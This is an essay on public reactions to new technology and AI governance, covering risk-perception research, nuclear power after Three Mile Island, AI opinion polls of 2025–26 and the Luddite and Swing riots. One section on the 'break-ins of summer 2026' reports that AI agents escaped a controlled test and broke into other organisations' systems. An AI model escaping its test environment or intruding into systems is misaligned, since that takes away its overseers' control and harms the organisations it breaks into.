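# How societies react to a powerful new technology, and what that means for governing advanced AI

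## Five reactions to a new technology, and whom they target

Several disciplines study how societies react to disruptive technology. Historians write about workers who broke machines, psychologists about why people dread some dangers and worry little about others, and scholars of international relations about governments that declare a technology vital to national survival. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has provoked all of these reactions at once, often within a single argument, so they are easy to confuse. People who think AI will escape human control, people who want lower electricity bills and people who want to beat China may all tell a pollster that they have strong views on AI, but they want quite different rules.

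### Transformative AI

*Transformative AI* is AI able to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) wrote this definition for a grant-making foundation in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and added a more detailed one because the first left so much to judgement. Neither definition requires a humanlike mind. Under the detailed one, AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a change, or if it could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016 or behind more than half of world wages. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI-centred technology could also count if it drove the change by itself.

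Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that most people who encountered the definition of transformative AI thought of the "4th industrial revolution" that business people talk about, which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and found that the change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death and the two world wars.

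Other authors set different thresholds for transformative AI. The expert survey in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) counted AI as transformative if it replaced humans in at least half of economically useful work. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compared four earlier definitions, found all of them somewhat ambiguous and proposed three levels. It reserves "radically transformative" for change on the scale of the industrial revolution and uses "transformative" for change more like that brought by electricity. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the generative AI of 2024 might already have been starting to meet that looser standard. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether transformative AI is close, because they define it differently.

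### Tool or agent

AI researchers use the word *agent* for a system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. A loom, by contrast, does nothing until somebody runs it. A chatbot asked for a recipe answers once, while a coding agent asked to repair a program reads the files, makes a change, runs the tests and, if they fail, tries something else.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and draws four properties from them: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how far the system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. These properties come in degrees and don't require mental states like ours. A robot can cross a room and do complex work there without holding anything like a human belief about the room. Some scholars require more, and *Towards Agentic AI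 Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, repeats an older textbook standard that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observation and learning.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent worked alone for a median of about 45 seconds at a time. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled in three months, to over 45 minutes. These data come from one company, cover one product, and end in early 2026. Readers often confuse such durations with the time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is an estimate of how hard a task an agent can manage. A two-hour horizon means the agent has an even chance of success on a task that takes a human expert two hours, though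 the agent may finish much sooner.

People disagree about whether any of this makes AI more than a tool. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience at Davos that AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent", and compared it to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a tool people can and should control, and reject the idea that it is a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the label does not imply that AI is trivial. An essay from the Oxford Internet Institute defends the tool view by arguing that agency requires forethought, intention and self-reflection, which machines currently lack.

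Part of this disagreement is about what "agent" means. Software that works through forty steps on its own meets Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition but not the Oxford one, and both classifications can be right. The factual disagreement is about whether people will keep control. Harari expects agents to escape it, as hired mercenaries have sometimes done, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep it and to spend more and more of their working time exercising it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's thin definition doesn't settle that question or establish that an AI system has interests of its own.

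### The five reactions

*Fear* combines unease with the judgement that a technology could do serious harm. It need not target anyone or lead to any particular action, and many people fear something for years without ever attending a meeting about it.

*Resistance* is organised action to stop, slow or change the use of a technology, from petitions to machine-breaking. People may resist a technology without fearing it. For example, a weaver could know exactly what a power loom did and object to its effect on wages.

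*Outgroup hostility* is ill will towards a group that people see as "them" rather than "us". Psychologists who study threats between groups distinguish perceived threats to a group's jobs, resources, safety or power (realistic threats) from perceived threats to what makes the group distinct or valued (identity threats). AI is relevant here only if people see it as a "them" or if it provokes hostility towards some human group.

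*Zero-sum belief* is the belief, true or not, that one side can gain only what another side loses. It has no fixed target. A worker may hold it about employers, residents of a town about the next town, or a minister about a foreign power.

*Securitisation* means presenting a matter as a threat to survival in order to persuade an audience to accept measures outside normal politics. The speaker names what is threatened (the "referent object"), such as the nation or humanity. The attempt fails if the audience isn't persuaded. An official can securitise AI without being afraid of it.

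The five reactions are of different kinds: an emotion, a way of behaving, an attitude toward a group, a belief about gains and losses, and a public claim. One person can have several of them at once, and each can occur without the others.

### A town meeting

In a hypothetical town of 9,000 people, a company has applied to build a data centre, a building full of computers that train and run AI, on the site of a closed paper mill. Five residents speak at the hearing.

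A retired pharmacist opposes the plan out of fear. She has read that AI could help a stranger design a poison, and nobody from the company will tell her what the machines will be used for.

The dairy farmer who follows her doesn't share that worry, and he likes using a chatbot for his invoices. But he has collected 600 signatures asking the council to refuse the permit until the company publishes how much water it will draw in August. His reaction is resistance, and the dispute is over who bears the technology's burdens.

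Then a school bus driver gets up. She says "they" already answer the phone at the clinic and mark her son's essays, and now they are moving in next door. At first she means the machines, but halfway through she starts talking about the foreign crews who will come to install the equipment. Her reaction is outgroup hostility in both cases.

The owner of the hardware shop is in favour because he sees the choice as zero-sum. He believes that if the town says no, the next county will get the building, and every dollar of tax it collects will be a dollar the town has lost. He may be wrong, since the company might build in both places.

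The last speaker, a former air force officer, also supports the permit. He says that China builds these sites without holding hearings and that his own country's survival depends on staying ahead, so the council should waive the environmental review and vote tonight. He is securitising the permit, and the nation is the referent object, the thing he says is under threat.

A local paper could accurately report three against and two in favour, but that count would barely help the council. A binding limit on water use would satisfy the farmer but not the pharmacist. Proof that the next county never made a bid would refute the shop owner's argument but not the officer's. Only the officer has asked the council to set aside its own procedure.

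Each of these reasons can also support either side. The pharmacist might back the building if she feared foreign AI more than domestic AI. The shop owner would oppose it if he decided that the company could profit only at the town's expense. Someone could use the officer's form of argument to demand a ban by saying that humanity, rather than the nation, is in danger.

### Four targets

The bus driver switches from one target to another in her speech, seemingly without noticing. People reacting to AI can target the machines, the firms that build them, other people such as migrants, or rival states.

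Real protests also blur these distinctions. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) describe graffiti on the walls of Mila, a research institute in Montréal, that called for burning data centres. They also describe protest posters about killer robots, surveillance cameras and the amount of water that chatbots use. They argue that this happens because "AI" can mean a method, a product, a building or an imagined future machine, and speakers switch between these meanings without saying so. They add that talking about AI as an autonomous agent gives the public a scapegoat and draws attention away from the companies that decided to build and sell it.

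That warning is worth keeping even if one accepts the thin definition of an agent, because even when a system acts without step-by-step direction, a firm chose to release it. Luccioni and LaCroix are less convincing when they say that the main promoters of catastrophic warnings are the heads, chief scientists and investors of the AI laboratories, for whom alarm works as advertising. By their own account, some of the field's most respected researchers have issued such warnings, and thousands of researchers and policymakers have signed open letters to stop or pause development. They also make claims about motives and effects without measuring either.

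A finding about how people react to one target is often a poor guide to how they react to another, even within AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from non-lethal decision support to fully autonomous lethal force. People who saw AI as beneficial were much more supportive of these uses. Moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous lethal force and had no broad link to support across the six uses. People who saw AI as risky were also more supportive, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Jungherr and colleagues suggest these people may think that if a technology is dangerous, their own army should have it, but the survey can't confirm this.

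Worry about AI is a poor guide to what people think of AI in the army, so nobody should infer their views about migrants or China from it without further argument. In his speech, Harari explicitly links AI to immigration. He calls AI systems immigrants who will take jobs, change the culture and have doubtful political loyalties, though he says he isn't sure those complaints are true of all human immigrants. The analogy is vivid, but to turn it into evidence, a researcher would have to measure hostility to AI and to immigrants in the same people, or show that whatever raises one also raises the other.

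### Governance, and what the evidence can show

*Governance* covers any rule that limits or directs how people build and use a technology, whoever makes the rule. For AI, this includes local permits, national law, companies' commitments about their own products, and international agreements such as arms-control treaties. Rules are being made or disputed at all these levels. Luccioni and LaCroix list temporary halts to data-centre construction in San Francisco, in Hamilton, Ontario, in New York State and in Thailand. Jungherr and colleagues mention the Pentagon's public dispute with the AI company Anthropic over the limits the company sought to place on military use of its systems.

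The level matters because different rules need different definitions. A town can refuse a permit for a building without defining AI, so Luccioni and LaCroix's argument that policy to govern "AI" must fail if the term names no unified class of technology seems too strong. A national statute on AI agents does face the problem they describe. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer a partial solution, which is to grade the rules by degree of autonomy, since one standard for every agent would burden the harmless ones or leave the dangerous ones with too little oversight.

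People who disagree about the nature of AI also tend to disagree about when to act. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that as the economy, the military and daily life come to depend on AI, restraint will require greater sacrifices and may lose public support, although job losses or misuse could increase that support. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute warns that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Several kinds of evidence bear on these political forecasts.

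Surveys record what people say at a given moment and which opinions go together. They are a poor guide to why people hold those opinions, and a worse one to what anyone will do. Surveys of experts have the same limits. Karnofsky, for example, gave little weight to polls of AI researchers because he believed most of them were answering off the cuff.

Researchers can test what causes a reaction by randomly giving people different versions of a question, so that any difference in the answers comes from the wording. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 experiment in the United States in which 41% of people supported autonomous weapons when they were presented as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives. Support was 61% when the weapons were presented as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives. So a good part of the opposition depended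 on the weapons' purpose and effectiveness. But the comparison changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects, and people may react differently to a real war than to a short description on a screen.

Historical statistics (wages, riots, votes, factory output) come from situations where the stakes were real and the outcome is known, but they are hard to apply to the present. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David's work on electrification. Factories did not get the full productivity gains until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign them around the new power source. This is good evidence about electricity, but someone who expects AI agents to do much of the redesigning will not accept it as a forecast for AI.

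Discourse analysis is the close reading of speeches, laws, posters and news reports. It is the natural method for studying securitisation, because securitisation consists of public claims. Researchers can use it to establish who called AI a threat to survival, what they said was threatened, and which measure they were supporting. They cannot use it to measure how many listeners believed the claim.

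Formal models show what follows from assumptions about the players, their choices and what each stands to gain. A model can show that if two governments each expect the other to build a technology, and each thinks coming second is the worst result, they will race to build it even though both would prefer that neither did. Finding out whether Washington and Beijing see their choices that way requires evidence from archives, interviews and polls.

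## Fear: how people judge the danger of something new

The pharmacist at the town meeting was afraid of a poison that, as far as she knew, nobody had made yet, so past deaths can't explain her fear. In the 1970s, psychologists began measuring judgements of danger by asking people to compare hazards that had little in common. Nuclear power became their main example because experts and the public disagreed about it so sharply.

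### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, including vaccinations, swimming, handguns and nuclear power. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first. Members of a business club ranked it eighth, and a group of 15 professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth.

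Experts seemed to judge risk by deaths per year. Their ratings closely followed technical estimates of annual deaths, which the researchers found for 25 of the items, while lay ratings followed those estimates only loosely. Lay people feared nuclear power because of what might happen in a disastrous year, even though they gave it the lowest death estimate on the list for an ordinary year. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 nuclear deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. An official American study of reactor safety had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, and the odds against it happening in the next year at about 2,000,000 to 1.

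Disaster potential mattered much less for most of the other items, so the researchers also had people rate each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether those exposed to it had chosen the risk and whether they could control it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together. Risks that people run voluntarily, for instance, also tend to seem familiar and controllable. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scales behind many overlapping ones. It approximates a hazard's (standardised) rating on each characteristic as

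rating ≈ a × F₁ + b × F₂

where F₁ and F₂ are the hazard's scores on two underlying factors, and a and b show how strongly that characteristic depends on each factor. Two factors were enough to represent all nine characteristics.

Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) made the two factors famous, using a larger study of 81 hazards. *Dread* combines a feeling of horror with a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. *Unfamiliarity*, which Slovic called "unknown risk", is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both factors, handguns only on dread, and microwave ovens, still fairly new at the time, only on unfamiliarity. Dread was the better predictor of how risky lay people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government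 to regulate it.

The experts' ratings in *Rating the Risks* had no relation to any of the nine characteristics. It is reasonable to care whether people agreed to run a risk and whether a single accident could make a region uninhabitable. A count of annual deaths leaves out both, so the experts weren't necessarily right where others disagreed with them. But dread doesn't make an accident that kills 100,000 people any more likely. The two groups were partly answering different questions and partly disagreeing about the odds.

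The original samples were small and mostly local, though a repeat in 1987 gave similar results. The analysis averages over people before looking for factors, so it describes why some hazards frighten people more than others but is a poor guide to why one person is more frightened than another.

### Signal value

Slovic noticed that the harm an accident does poorly predicts how the public will react. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little alarm beyond their families and friends, because everyone knows roughly how often trains crash. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause an uproar if people take it as a warning of worse to come. He called this warning content the accident's *signal value*.

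Simple arithmetic shows why such a reaction can be rational. Suppose engineers estimate that a new kind of plant will have a serious accident once in 10,000 years of operation. Someone thinks there is a 95% chance that this estimate is right and a 5% chance that the true rate is once in 500 years. Then a plant has an accident in its first year. This is 20 times as likely if the engineers are wrong, so by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence) the 5% becomes about 51%. The accident rate this person should expect has risen more than fivefold, even if nobody was hurt. One more train wreck would hardly change their estimate of railway safety, because that estimate already rests on a century of records.

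Almost everyone learns about accidents secondhand, though. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why events that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern and large economic effects. In their account, journalists, officials, campaigners and neighbours can make a risk seem larger or smaller as they pass on information about it. This framework helps organise explanations, but it doesn't predict which accidents will provoke a strong reaction. It's also easy to misuse, since calling a reaction "amplified" assumes that somebody knows how strong it should be.

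### Nuclear power after 1979

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling. Operators misread their instruments and made the problem worse, and part of the core melted. The containment building held. The roughly two million people living nearby received, on average, less radiation than a chest X-ray gives, and later studies found no clear effect on their health. But officials contradicted one another for days, and the governor advised pregnant women and young children near the plant to leave. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident.

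In a 1977 New York Times/CBS poll, 69% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants. Just after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, 46% did. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned, killing about 30 workers and firefighters within months and forcing hundreds of thousands of people from their homes over the following years. UN agencies later projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people, and other estimates are much higher. Chernobyl's reactor design differed from American ones, so the accident was weak evidence about the danger of American reactors, but American support for new plants still fell to 34%.

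Three Mile Island also changed the rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year after the accident, and then demanded better operator training, redesigned control rooms and workable evacuation plans. The evacuation requirement effectively let local governments veto a plant. On Long Island, a utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham plant, but the county declared in 1983 that nobody could evacuate the area safely, and the plant never sold power commercially.

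People who think fear ended nuclear construction in the United States can point to costs. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, found that reactors under construction at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident ended up costing nearly three times as much per unit of capacity as those already finished, and took more than twice as long to build. Lovering and Nordhaus came from a think tank that favours nuclear power, but their data are also evidence against blaming the accident for the whole increase, since costs had already been climbing steeply among reactors finished before 1979.

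The timing of reactor orders is even harder to reconcile with that explanation. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only a handful a year from 1975 to 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 can't have caused a collapse in orders four years earlier. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had planned for, and high interest rates made any project that took ten years to build more expensive. Broader fear of nuclear power might have contributed, because campaigners had been fighting plants in court, and regulators had been adding requirements, since the start of the decade. But it is very hard to tell how many of those requirements were responses to public fear and how many to real engineering problems, though the accident showed that some of the problems were real.

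Other countries received the same signals and responded differently. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, then kept most of their reactors running for decades. Italians voted against it in 1987 and closed their plants. France, which had a single state-owned utility and gave local objectors few ways to intervene, kept building until reactors supplied about three-quarters of its electricity. The effect of fear therefore depended heavily on whether institutions gave frightened people a way to stop nuclear projects. In the United States, fear probably deepened and prolonged a decline that economics had begun, though nobody has a convincing estimate of how much of the decline it caused. The decline also led to deaths, because utilities burned more coal than they would have if the cancelled reactors had been running, and air pollution from coal kills people every year without making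 the news.

### Is it just another panic?

People who think the public is overreacting to AI often argue from history. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People greeted earlier technologies with alarm, and the alarm proved groundless.
2. The present fear of AI resembles that alarm.
3. So the present fear is probably groundless too.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the sociologist Stanley Cohen, who in 1972 described how scuffles between British youth gangs grew into a national scare. In a *moral panic*, a person, group or thing comes to seem a threat to society's values. Editors, politicians and clergy denounce it and propose remedies, and eventually the concern fades. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, builds on this to explain why the same worry keeps coming back with each new medium. In Greek myth, Sisyphus must push a boulder uphill forever because it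 always rolls back down. Orben's version has four stages:

- The public becomes worried about a new technology, usually on behalf of children.
- Politicians gain credit by sharing the worry, but leave it to scientists to find an answer.
- Scientists start again from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology.
- Before they have useful results, a newer technology appears and the public worries about that instead.

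In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency, and his work helped bring about restrictive laws. Researchers later asked nearly the same questions about television, video games and social media.

The preprint *Avoiding Irrelevance* gives the strongest version of the first premise, that mass adoption has repeatedly shown early concerns to be exaggerated and then inaccurate. Orben's own account undercuts this, because in her cycle a panic usually ends when the public's attention moves to something newer, which can happen even if the worry was true. The examples are also selective, since almost all of them concern children's entertainment. A list that included asbestos, leaded petrol and thalidomide, where the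 early warnings were right and regulators acted too late, would support the opposite lesson. Some fears also look groundless in hindsight because people acted on them. Engineers put containment buildings around reactors because they feared a meltdown, and when a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted, the building held in most of the radioactive material.

The second premise is partly true. Orben describes people treating technology as a force that nobody can steer, and politicians looking for easy headlines. Both are familiar from the debate about AI. But she also notes that critics in a media panic tend to think they are immune to the danger and worry about some weaker group. By contrast, many people who fear AI are worried about their own jobs, and some of the loudest warnings come from people who build it, whereas few of the adults who denounced comic books were comic-book artists.

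Even if both premises were true, they would describe how people react, while the conclusion is about the technology. A parent frightened by radio serials and a parent frightened by lead paint may behave the same way, though only the fear of lead paint is justified. A record of false alarms is a reason to demand better evidence before believing the next one, but the record can't provide that evidence. And a small chance of an enormous harm may justify precautions even when most alarms are false.

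In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into individual premises. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist, argued that AI's catastrophic risks are manageable, partly because countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, argued that extinction leaves no second chance. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what, and seldom about current facts. So Yampolskiy could accept LeCun's history and still reject his conclusion, because he doubts there will be time for a countermeasure. The guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of the public, and the study didn't test whose premises are true.

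Orben expects that somebody will eventually invent a truly harmful technology, and she worries that scientists will be too slow to spot it before society comes to depend on it. She proposes making policy early, on incomplete evidence, then monitoring and correcting it, rather than waiting for the panic to pass.

### What people told pollsters in 2025 and 2026

Americans are more worried than hopeful about AI in nearly every recent poll, but the share who are worried depends a great deal on the answers pollsters offer. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a survey from 22 to 28 June 2026 on how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. In that survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, while 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally. In a poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans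 say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), published in October, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, which left almost nobody in the middle.

Two polls also found quite different shares of Americans saying that AI does more harm than good. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that 55% told Quinnipiac University in spring 2026 that it would do more harm in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. Bentley University and Gallup found nearly four in ten, up from 31%, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Their earlier rounds let people answer that harm and good are equal. The two polls' levels can't be compared, but both rose by a similar amount within a year. In the Gallup series, the rise followed two years of improving attitudes, so concern has not climbed steadily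 since chatbots appeared.

More people fear hacking and job losses from AI than extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs and 33% of it causing human extinction. A third is still a large share for a belief that sounded like science fiction a few years ago. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs overall, but 69% of employed respondents were not especially worried about losing their own.

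Slovic's second factor suggests that fear should ease as people get used to a technology. So far, that hasn't happened with AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of adults using chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, but they are also more pessimistic about it. Among them, 48% expect it to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Dread may matter more than unfamiliarity here, or using a chatbot for recipes may not familiarize people much with agents that act on their own. Both explanations are guesses, because none of these polls measured the two factors for AI directly.

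The same data show plenty of optimism. Half of the ABC poll's respondents said AI was good for them personally, including 57% of Republicans. In Pew's February survey, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. In a 2025 Gallup poll, reported in Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025), six in ten Americans expected AI to improve the country's scientific research, though only 43% expected it to help the economy. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that 43% of registered voters had a favourable opinion of AI in April 2026, including 54% of those in households earning $100,000 or more. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) found people generally willing to let AI handle medical as well as administrative tasks, so long as a human reviews the work.

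*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which most participants rejected statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". The article appeared in March 2026, but the researchers recruited their 402 participants online in June 2023, so its hopeful headline warrants caution.

Americans are also unusually worried about AI by international standards. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, the median share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 34%, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. Worry and widespread use coexist in Britain too, where YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found in October 2026 that half the public uses AI every week. Americans and South Koreans have access to much the same chatbots, so what the technology can do is unlikely to explain the gap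 between them on its own.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped a controlled OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Neither company knew at first. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

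On Slovic's account, these incidents should have had high signal value. As far as the public knows, nobody died, but the technology is new, its makers lost control of it for a time, and a worse version is easy to imagine. Politicians and AI researchers reacted loudly, but the available polls can't show whether the incidents changed ordinary Americans' minds.

Pew's 52% dates from two weeks before the attack, so it is only a baseline. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports the closest thing to a repeated measurement, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question began in March. But the August poll was also taken after the attack, and if its sample was about the same size, random error alone could produce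 a difference of nearly four points in either direction. Even a large rise would have had several possible causes, because between the two polls a researcher at Anthropic resigned with a warning about human extinction, and major AI companies called for a slowdown, which 69% of respondents said they had followed in the news.

Comparing different pollsters' results doesn't help much in judging whether opinion changed over the summer. Pew found in February that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% said "too fast". But Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, Pew's figure was 75%, so alarm could seem to have held steady or fallen, depending on which Pew figure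 is used. More likely, the two questions measure slightly different things.

If the attack did frighten people, it may have frightened some more than others. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it stayed flat, at 45% and then 44%. Both groups could read the same news about the break-ins, so something besides the events must explain the difference, perhaps trust in the people now governing AI. But the two polls were three years apart, and the gap could have opened at any time between them. To isolate the attack's effect, a pollster would need to have asked the same people the same question in early July and again at the end of the month.

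## Resistance: who fights a technology, and why

English knitters had been using knitting frames for about two centuries when the Luddites began breaking them in 1811. The knitters understood the machines better than almost anyone, so the unfamiliarity that Slovic measured can't explain the attacks. Fear and resistance often go together, as they did among opponents of nuclear power, but these knitters objected to how their employers were using the machines.

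### The Luddites

Merchants called hosiers rented hand-operated stocking frames to knitters in and around Nottingham and paid them by the piece. A good stocking came off the frame in its final shape. A wide frame instead made a broad sheet of fabric, which workers cut up and sewed into stockings. These "cut-ups" took less time and skill to make, and as Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking* explains, knitters earned less for them. Knitters also objected to "colts", workers who hadn't served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. Even the wide frames were hardly new, since they dated from 1776.

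In February 1811, knitters broke into workshops at Arnold, near Nottingham, and removed wires the frames needed to run. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they left the wires in churches and would return them if the hosiers paid fair prices in cash, hired only apprenticed men and stopped using larger frames for cut-ups. The hosiers didn't agree, and on 11 March knitters destroyed about 60 frames. In November a group attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell. One of them died of a gunshot, but the rest got in, destroyed the furniture and every wide frame, and left the standard frames alone. Later that month, knitters broke some standard frames whose operators were working for reduced wages.

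The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, an imaginary leader. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* reproduces a note from December 1811 that threatens informers with death in his name. In a declaration reproduced in the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, other knitters made a legal case instead, claiming that a royal charter empowered them to destroy frames that made goods "in a fraudulent and deceitful manner".

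In 1812 the attacks spread north. Lancashire crowds broke power looms, and in Yorkshire the most active Luddites were croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds. A new shearing frame did this work with less skilled labour, though not as well (Binfield 2004, *Writings of the Luddites*). In April, soldiers helped fight off an attack on Rawfolds Mill, and two Luddites died. George Mellor and others then murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall.

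The government sent 12,000 troops, far more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808 to fight Napoleon's armies (Hobsbawm, 1952, *The machine breakers*). The UK Parliament's *Frame Breaking Act* of 20 March 1812 also made it a capital crime to destroy a stocking or lace frame, or to break into a building intending to do so. The previous maximum sentence was 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. Anyone who rented a frame and found it broken now had to tell the owner within 24 hours and go to a magistrate within 48, or risk a fine and prison. One objection recorded in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, was that Britain's list of capital offences was already disgracefully long. Parliament's next *Frame Breaking Act* replaced death with transportation, but another act, *Punishment of Persons Destroying Stocking or Lace Frames*, restored the death penalty in 1817.

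It is hard to tell whether the 1812 Act deterred anybody. Griffin calls it ineffectual because frame-breaking continued into March, but the Act only became law on 20 March. The Yorkshire attacks in April aren't a good test either, since the Act didn't cover shearing frames. Luddism ended after the authorities used soldiers and spies and, in January 1813, hanged 17 men at York, including Mellor. But Binfield notes that food prices also fell, some employers made concessions, and the government lifted wartime restrictions that had cut off export markets.

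Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered villages and had no strike fund, so a hosier could easily find someone to work during a strike. But nobody could work on a broken frame, and the hosier usually owned it. Hobsbawm concludes that the Midlands Luddites weren't fighting new machinery. That seems right about their aims, even though they singled out wide frames, but it doesn't fit the croppers, who were fighting a machine that could do their job.

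### The Captain Swing riots

English farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing grain by hand, beating it loose from its husks. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began breaking these machines, and unrest spread across 45 counties. Many threatening letters were signed "Swing". Historians had long blamed the unrest on the machines, but also on the poor harvest, stingy poor relief and news of revolution in France.

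In *Rage against the Machines*, the economists Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the effect of threshing machines on unrest. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning the machines, and added those recorded in official farming surveys. They matched these records to about 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest between 1830 and 1832, across 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with at least one recorded machine, compared with 13.6% of those with none.

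Their basic estimate comes from a regression,

riots = β₀ + β₁ × machines + controls + error

where the controls include population density, the share of people in farming and the distance from the first riots. They estimated β₁ at between 0.35 and 0.39 extra riots per recorded machine, while the average parish had 0.31 riots in total.

But this correlation could mislead. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Or harsh employers may have been more likely both to buy machines and to provoke riots for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth therefore needed something that affected where farmers used machines but had no other connection with unrest, and they chose soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on light soils rather than heavy clay. Compared with a parish that had no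 heavy soil, one with nothing else had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots, after controls. If soil affected riots only through the machines, then each machine caused

0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots.

Heavy soil had no clear relationship with poor relief, occupations or unrest before 1830, which makes it more plausible that soil affected unrest only through machines. But the bad harvest of 1830 might have hurt wheat-growing parishes more than others, whether or not they used machines.

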